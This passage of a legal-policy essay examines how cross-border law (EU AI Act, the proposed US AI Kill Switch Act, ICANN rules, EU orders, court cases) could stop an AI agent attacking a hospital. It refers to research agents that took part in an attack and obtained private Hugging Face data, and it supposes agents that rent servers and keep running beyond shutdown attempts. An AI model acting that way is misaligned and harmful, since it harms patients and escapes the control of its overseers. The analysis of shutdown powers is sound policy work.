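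Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told MLex that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission says that a company's internal use of a model may count as placing it on the market, and that it will assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not provide enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

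Whether the exemption applies may differ from model to model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack, so the exemption is most likely to cover that one. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the exemption is harder to claim for any model that was already on sale. The Commission could also cite the Act's preamble, which excludes purely internal uses only if they do not affect people's rights. The agents may have affected those rights by obtaining some private data from Hugging Face.

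Even if the Act applies, withdrawing the model from the market would change nothing, because nobody outside the company could use it. A request to reduce the risk, for example by isolating future tests better, would be more useful, but the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern.

### Proposals for emergency shutdowns

In July 2026, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

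The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. The department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Tom's Hardware describes the power as applying to deployed models, so the power might not have covered OpenAI's internal research model. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

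An American order could have effects abroad, because a company in California that runs its model in data centres in Ireland and Japan can shut it down in all of them from California. US warrants for data already reach abroad in a similar way. American leverage over a foreign developer would again depend on the developer's customers or assets in the United States.

The bill would give Germany no power of its own, so if an American model were attacking the hospital in Munich, German officials would have to persuade the Department of Homeland Security to act. The United States also has other ways to restrict its developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

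The Kill Switch Act puts the duty on the developer, not on the cloud company that owns the machines. California came closer to imposing a duty on cloud companies in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the resources a customer used to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. California left this requirement out of SB 53, which it passed in 2025.

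Requiring cloud companies to shut down models could stop copies that the developer no longer controls, but the law would need a rule on whose orders the companies must obey. SB 1047 had no procedure for foreign requests, so German investigators who wanted an American data centre to stop a customer's model would have had to ask American authorities for help.

Even if Congress passed the Kill Switch Act, it might not cover the hospital attack. An agent that attacks a hospital on criminals' instructions is still under their control. Whether its conduct is "unintended" depends on whether the word refers to the criminals' intentions or the developer's.

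## Why cross-border law obtains data more readily than it stops systems

The table compares the main instruments in the hospital case. Its last column assumes that everyone does what the law requires and nothing more.

| Instrument | Who receives it | What it requires or allows | Time limit | Who may refuse | Does the program still run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under a US executive agreement | Provider in the other country | Disclosure or interception, if the issuing state's law binds the provider | None | Provider can object, and its government can block the order | Yes |
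| EU production order | Provider's addressee in the EU | Handing over stored data | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Executing state, and provider on narrow grounds | Yes |
| EU preservation order | The same | Keeping data, at first for 60 days | Without undue delay | Provider, on narrow grounds | Yes |
| Budapest Convention request | Another government | Searching a computer and securing its data | None | The other government | Yes, if police only copy the disc |
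| European Investigation Order | Authority in another member state | Gathering evidence, which can include taking the server | 120 days, or about 24 hours to decide on urgent protection of evidence | Executing state | Yes, if police only copy the disc |
| EU freezing order | Authority in another member state | Keeping property available for confiscation | 96 hours if urgent | Executing state | Depends on how the authority freezes the server |
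| US restraining order for a foreign case | US Justice Department, then a court | Keeping property available for confiscation | None | Justice Department or court | Yes, unless the court also has the server disconnected |
| EU removal order | Hosting company | Removing public terrorist content | 1 hour | Executing state can annul it after removal | Yes |
| EU consumer protection request | Authority in another member state | Stopping a trader's infringement, if necessary by taking the domain name | 6 months | The other authority | Yes, perhaps without its domain name |
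| British suspension order | Company that controls an IP address or domain name | Preventing access to it | Set by the judge | A foreign firm with no British assets can ignore it | Yes, but without that address or name |
| Australian disruption warrant | Australian police | Altering or deleting data | Valid for 90 days | The country where the computer is, if police know it | No, on that computer |
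| Japanese neutralisation power | Japanese police or military | Disabling a hostile server | None | An independent Japanese commission | No, on that computer |
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | Provider of an AI model | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None | Provider, at the risk of a fine | Yes, if the attackers have their own copy |

Only the Australian and Japanese powers target the program itself, and in both cases officers do the work instead of the hosting firm. Three instruments, the EU's production, preservation and removal orders, let one country's authorities give a binding order directly to a company in another country and rely on the company's country to punish disobedience. Production and preservation orders are for data, and removal orders cover only terrorist material that the public can see.

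At least five things could explain this pattern: what providers may already do without an order, who the law was made for, how often authorities want each kind of help, how much damage a mistake causes, and how far countries agree.

### What providers may do without an order

American law forbade providers to give foreign governments the content of messages, but had no similar ban on suspending a customer. If a British detective asked a hosting firm in Ohio to switch off a customer's server, the firm could lawfully agree, but it could not normally hand over the customer's e-mails. If governments make agreements mainly to remove legal obstacles like this, their agreements would cover data but not suspension. The CLOUD Act fits that prediction closely, because its agreements lift the ban on disclosure without creating a duty to disclose.

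Hosting firms' terms of service usually let them suspend customers. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also gives them some legal protection when they remove material in good faith, and it shields online companies from most claims over what other people publish.

For many domain names, suspension is now a duty rather than only a right. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars that have "actionable evidence" that someone is using a name for certain kinds of abuse to promptly do whatever is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it. The list in ICANN's *Advisory* includes malware, phishing and botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. A registry must act itself or at least send the evidence to the registrar.

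This comes closer to what the hospital needs than most of the treaties do. The hospital's IT staff could report the domain name to the registrar in Helsinki without going through a prosecutor or a central authority. The registrar would have to investigate even if the report was incomplete. ICANN's definitions are also technical, so they should cover an attack by an AI agent even if no person had committed a crime. Several of the criminal law instruments could fail in that case.

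But the duty covers only generic endings such as .com, while national ones such as .de and .uk have their own rules. It also has no fixed deadline. In one of ICANN's examples, a registrar suspends a newly registered phishing domain within two business days, which could mean Tuesday for a report made on a Saturday. ICANN says a registrar may have to act faster if there is a risk of imminent harm.

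In the first two months, ICANN's enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 domain names and disable 328 phishing websites, according to ICANN (2024). The DNS Research Federation's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025), which covers September 2024 to March 2025, found that the time taken to act on abuse had improved, but slowly.

Voluntary and contractual suspension explain the American agreements well, but not why governments have done so little about the firms that refuse. ICANN has no contract requiring hosting firms to suspend service, and Britain responded to several hundred refusals a year with an order that many foreign companies can ignore. The EU went further for data by letting prosecutors order companies to hand over a server's contents. It could also have let them order the same companies to suspend the server, with the same fines for refusing.

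### Law made for criminal cases

Most of these instruments belong to criminal procedure, where the aim is to identify a suspect and prove a case. One would expect law made for prosecutors to require an offence and to treat the possible loss of evidence as the reason for urgency.

Much cross-border law makes it easier to obtain data than to stop systems. A European production order requires a past offence, danger to patients is not a ground for an urgent freeze, and the Budapest Convention's round-the-clock contact points are not tasked with stopping attacks. Powers to disable systems often come from other fields of law, such as consumer protection and product regulation.

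The European Commission's research for its production orders may have strengthened the law's tendency to favour obtaining data over stopping systems. The survey that Vazquez Maymir traced was about electronic evidence, and police officers gave most of the answers. Hospital IT departments would probably have reported different problems.

However, police also want to stop crime when they cannot prosecute it. Australian police use disruption warrants to do this, and Britain created suspension orders partly because foreign companies had refused police requests for help. Even Britain's agreement with the United States has so far produced little evidence for British trials, because Britain has used it mostly for interception and prosecutors can seldom present the results in court.

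The needs of prosecutors therefore explain the conditions and deadlines in these laws better than they explain the lack of a power to suspend servers. Police got intelligence interception into an agreement about data, and they might have got that power too if governments had been willing to grant it.

### How often authorities ask

Authorities request data much more often than they order online infrastructure to be shut down. EU authorities made about 300,000 data requests to eight large companies in 2024, whereas the British government expects to seek about 450 suspension orders a year. Given this difference, it would make sense for officials to start with data.

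Counting requests without legal force narrows the gap. European authorities made almost 190,000 referrals of suspected terrorist content in a little over three years, or nearly 60,000 a year. That is about a fifth of yearly data requests, and the referrals cover only one kind of crime.

Recorded demand also depends on which orders the law provides. A detective who knows that no order will stop a foreign server has no reason to apply for one, so the case does not appear in any statistics. The Home Office could estimate the demand for suspension orders only because police chiefs had counted the voluntary requests that companies refused.

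Governments have built channels for obtaining data even where few requests are made. American authorities have sent few requests to British providers, and Australia has made little use of its own agreement. The number of requests is a poor measure of a power's value, because one order that stops an attack on four hospitals may be worth more than a hundred orders for subscriber details.

Demand is a good explanation of why governments began with data, but it doesn't explain as well why they have added so little else in the more than twenty years since the Budapest Convention.

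### Harm to bystanders, and the missing trial

Disabling a shared machine, IP address or domain name may also take down other customers' websites, while copying a disc leaves them working. If this risk shaped the law, we would expect disabling orders to be narrower than disclosure orders and to require more checks beforehand.

ICANN's rules fit the prediction. In another of its examples, someone has set up a phishing page under a car dealership chain's domain name. The registrar can suspend only the whole domain, which would also disrupt the chain's e-mail and its franchisees' websites, so it leaves the domain active and asks the chain to remove the page by a set date. Investigators could get data about the page without disrupting the e-mail or the websites.

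Courts are also less likely to review a disabling order later. A defendant can challenge improperly obtained evidence at trial, but disabling a server may never lead to a trial, and the server's owner may not want to sue a foreign police force. The Fundamental Rights Agency found no court challenges to the EU's removal orders by the end of 2024, which is consistent with this.

Two Canadian judges made a related objection in a dispute between Google and Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia. Equustek sued a distributor, Datalink, in 2011, accusing it of relabelling Equustek's products and using Equustek's trade secrets to build a rival device. Datalink abandoned the case, left the province and kept selling from an unknown location in violation of several court orders.

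Google agreed to remove 345 of Datalink's web pages from results on its Canadian site, but Datalink moved the material to new pages. In 2014, a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide until the trial. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that order by seven votes to two in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017).

The majority justified this disabling order partly by comparing it to a disclosure order. Canadian courts can already use a Norwich order to make an innocent company identify a wrongdoer who has used its services, and they can order a bank to freeze a defendant's money. In both cases, the court needs the company's help to prevent harm, and the majority thought the same was true of Google. Courts thus drew on their established power to obtain information when developing a newer power to make websites harder to find.

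The two dissenting judges thought the temporary order was in effect permanent, because Equustek already had more than it had asked for in its original claim and so had little reason to go to trial. Graham Smith pointed out on Inforrm (2017), a media law blog, that Equustek had received permission in June 2012 to seek final judgment and had not done so. The dissenting judges also objected that a court would have to keep updating the list of websites, and they doubted that the order worked, because people could still reach the sites through other search engines, links and e-mail.

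Equustek eventually went to trial and won in 2020. The judge found that Datalink had stolen Equustek's trade secrets, and later banned Datalink permanently from marketing the device. But Google had taken no part in the trial, which did not settle how long Google should have to hide the websites. In March 2023, almost nine years after the worldwide order, Google and Equustek were still arguing about whether the order should become permanent, according to the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2023). The court let Google see the trial evidence so that it could respond.

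The dissent's worry is therefore reasonable, though interception raises a similar one. A wiretap also captures the messages of innocent people who contact the suspect, and British wiretap material is rarely challenged at trial. Yet the United States lets Britain obtain thousands of wiretaps a year from American companies. The law may treat the two differently because people notice when a website disappears but usually never find out that the police have copied their messages. If so, disabling orders would attract more complaints even when they did less harm.

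Lawmakers can also limit the damage from mistakes by making companies keep what they take down, as the EU does with terrorist content. A hosting firm could likewise disconnect one customer's server and keep a copy. Harm to bystanders is a strong argument against suspending a shared address or a hijacked website, but a much weaker one against disconnecting a server that only the attackers use.

### Disagreement about what should come down

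Removing a website, unlike obtaining data from abroad, may change what people in other countries can see, and other governments may think the website should stay. If such disagreement is what limits disabling orders, they should work between countries that agree and fail between those that don't.

Google argued in the Canadian case that a worldwide order might conflict with other countries' laws, but the majority called this theoretical. Google had acknowledged that most countries would probably regard selling pirated products as wrong, and it could ask the Canadian courts to change the order if a real conflict arose. The order also required Google to act only where it controlled its search engine. The courts in British Columbia had power over Google because it did business there.

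Google then went to a federal court in California. In November 2017, Judge Edward Davila held that Section 230 protected Google's listing of the websites and that the Canadian order was therefore unenforceable in the United States, according to EFF's *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017). Google took this ruling back to the court in British Columbia, which refused to change its order. The court reasoned that the American decision prevented enforcement of the order in American courts but did not show that obeying it would break American law, according to an update to the law firm Proskauer's *California Court Enjoins Canadian Court's Global De-Listing Order to Google* (2017).

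The prediction does not fit this case very well. Canada and the United States both protect trade secrets, yet their courts reached opposite conclusions about Google's duty to help. The Canadian order stayed in force despite the American decision because Google had business in Canada that it did not want to lose.

Australia's dispute with X involved a subject on which countries disagree more. On 15 April 2024, an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a livestreamed sermon in Sydney. The next day, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. Meta received a separate notice and removed the material it identified, according to *Global content orders* (2024), a legal analysis from Bond University. X blocked the posts only for users with Australian IP addresses.

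People in Australia could get around the block with a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. The Commissioner therefore asked for a court order to hide the posts from everyone in the world. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia granted a temporary order on 22 April but on 13 May refused to extend it.

The judge agreed with the Commissioner that the law was meant to protect everyone physically in Australia, including VPN users, and that X could reasonably have chosen to take the posts down everywhere. But the notice could require X to do only what was reasonable. A worldwide block would have controlled what people with no connection to Australia could see, which is normally a matter for their own governments. Experts on American law agreed that an American court would not enforce the order, and the video was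 also available on other websites.

eSafety's *Notice of Discontinuance* (2024) shows that the Commissioner dropped the court case on 5 June. According to eSafety, a separate challenge to the notice the Commissioner had issued ended by agreement, so the tribunal never ruled on whether issuing it was right.

On 29 July 2024, a teenager in Britain searched X for the video minutes before leaving home to murder three girls in Southport. The official inquiry's *Phase 1 report, volume 1*, published in April 2026, concluded that he had probably watched it. Nobody can know whether a worldwide block would have made a difference, because he might have found the video elsewhere and had been preoccupied with extreme violence for years.

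In January 2025, British ministers asked platforms to remove the video. TikTok and Meta said they had done so, but X kept it up with a content warning. The inquiry's chair called X's decision deeply regrettable but did not recommend a power to order removal, because Parliament had chosen to let adults see material that is harmful but legal. Instead, the chair recommended that the government consider giving senior coroners and public inquiries a way to obtain data from perpetrators' social media accounts.

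Information was not always easy to get from X either. It read the inquiry's demand narrowly and did not supply the attacker's posts or likes, whereas Meta was more forthcoming. The Commissioner had more success in Australia, where the Federal Court held in October 2024 that X had to answer questions about its measures against child sexual exploitation material, according to AdNews' *Federal Court says X was obliged to respond to eSafety transparency notice* (2024). That case is only loosely comparable to the one over the stabbing video, because X argued that the notice had gone to Twitter, the company it had replaced, and the reach of Australian law was not the main issue.

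The Google and X cases show why governments would struggle to agree on a general treaty on removing content. They are less relevant to stopping a program that is attacking a hospital, because the Budapest Convention requires its more than 80 parties to criminalize intentional attacks on computers, and few governments would defend ransomware as free speech. A government that protected the attackers could refuse to stop them, but it could also refuse a request for data.

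Countries also disagree about when to hand over data. The United States does not want to give Iran a dissident's e-mails, so it chooses its partners and keeps some control over cases that threaten free speech. Governments could use similar safeguards for disabling orders and limit those orders to malware.

### Fast orders and intrusive orders

Disabling orders are slow for reasons other than technical difficulty. The EU gives companies one hour to remove terrorist content and authorities 96 hours to carry out an urgent freeze. In both cases, a country acts on another's order before a full trial.

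Both examples come from inside the EU, where countries share a top court and have agreed to carry out one another's judicial orders. Production orders rely on the same arrangements. The United States has not accepted a comparable duty to enforce British orders, even for data. Trust between countries therefore matters as well as what they want from the provider, and that trust may explain why the fastest disabling order is European.

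Trust in British judges cannot explain why the British agreement covers wiretaps but not suspension. Live interception is among the most intrusive things police do. If the United States trusts British judges to approve it, it could presumably trust them to approve cutting off a server that is attacking a British hospital.

Part of the reason may be where an order takes effect. When Britain obtains messages from an American company, the company's service continues, and British officers use the information mostly in Britain. But having a server in Ohio switched off changes what happens in Ohio and perhaps for customers in many other countries. Justice Kennett relied on a similar distinction when refusing to let Australia decide what X could show the rest of the world. Even the EU's one-hour removal orders let a company leave the material visible outside the EU.

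This reasoning is persuasive for a video that some countries would rather keep online, but less so for the hospital attack, because the server in Ohio is already doing damage in Manchester. Switching it off would probably also protect hospitals in the United States.

### Data as the first step towards a shutdown

Supporters of the present system can reply that investigators often need data before they can shut anything down effectively. The logs from one server may reveal the others. Payment records may lead to the person who rents them, and an arrest could stop that person from renting more. Google removed hundreds of pages from Datalink's websites and the company made new ones, which shows the problem with acting on a partial list.

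Investigators can also use data to persuade a provider to act. A registrar has to suspend a domain name only when it has sufficient evidence of abuse, and a server's logs may supply that evidence. If investigators recover the formula that malware uses to choose new domain names, they can take it to the registry. ICANN says a registry may be the best company to deal with botnets that generate names this way, because the names may be spread across many registrars.

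Obtaining data before shutting down servers works well when the attackers stay in one place. A fake online shop may use the same server for months, so a production order with a ten-day deadline could reveal the whole operation in time. Acting sooner may even do less good, because if police switch off one server before they know about the others, the attackers have a chance to move.

The reply is much weaker if the program moves before the data arrive, or if the harm is immediate and patients suffer while investigators trace the rest of the network. It is also much weaker if the hosting firm hands over everything the law requires but refuses to cut off its customer. Faster disclosure would then help only if the records led police to someone they could arrest or to another company willing to act.

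An AI agent could make each of these situations more likely. If it could open accounts and rent machines for itself, the customer's details might lead only to other accounts it had opened. Arresting the person who launched it might not stop it if it could keep running without further instructions.

Investigators can sometimes get both the data and a shutdown. A hosting firm can copy a server and then cut its network connection, or cut the connection first if copying would take too long. Police could not watch live traffic once the server was disconnected, so they might still want a few hours' delay if they were close to finding the other servers.

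Suppose instead that the Munich investigators relied on disclosure followed by voluntary or contractual suspension. They would have the first server's logs by Saturday lunchtime and could send the registrar evidence against the domain name that afternoon. If the registrar took two business days, the name could still be working on Tuesday afternoon. By then, a program that rented a new server every six hours would be using about its fifteenth server.
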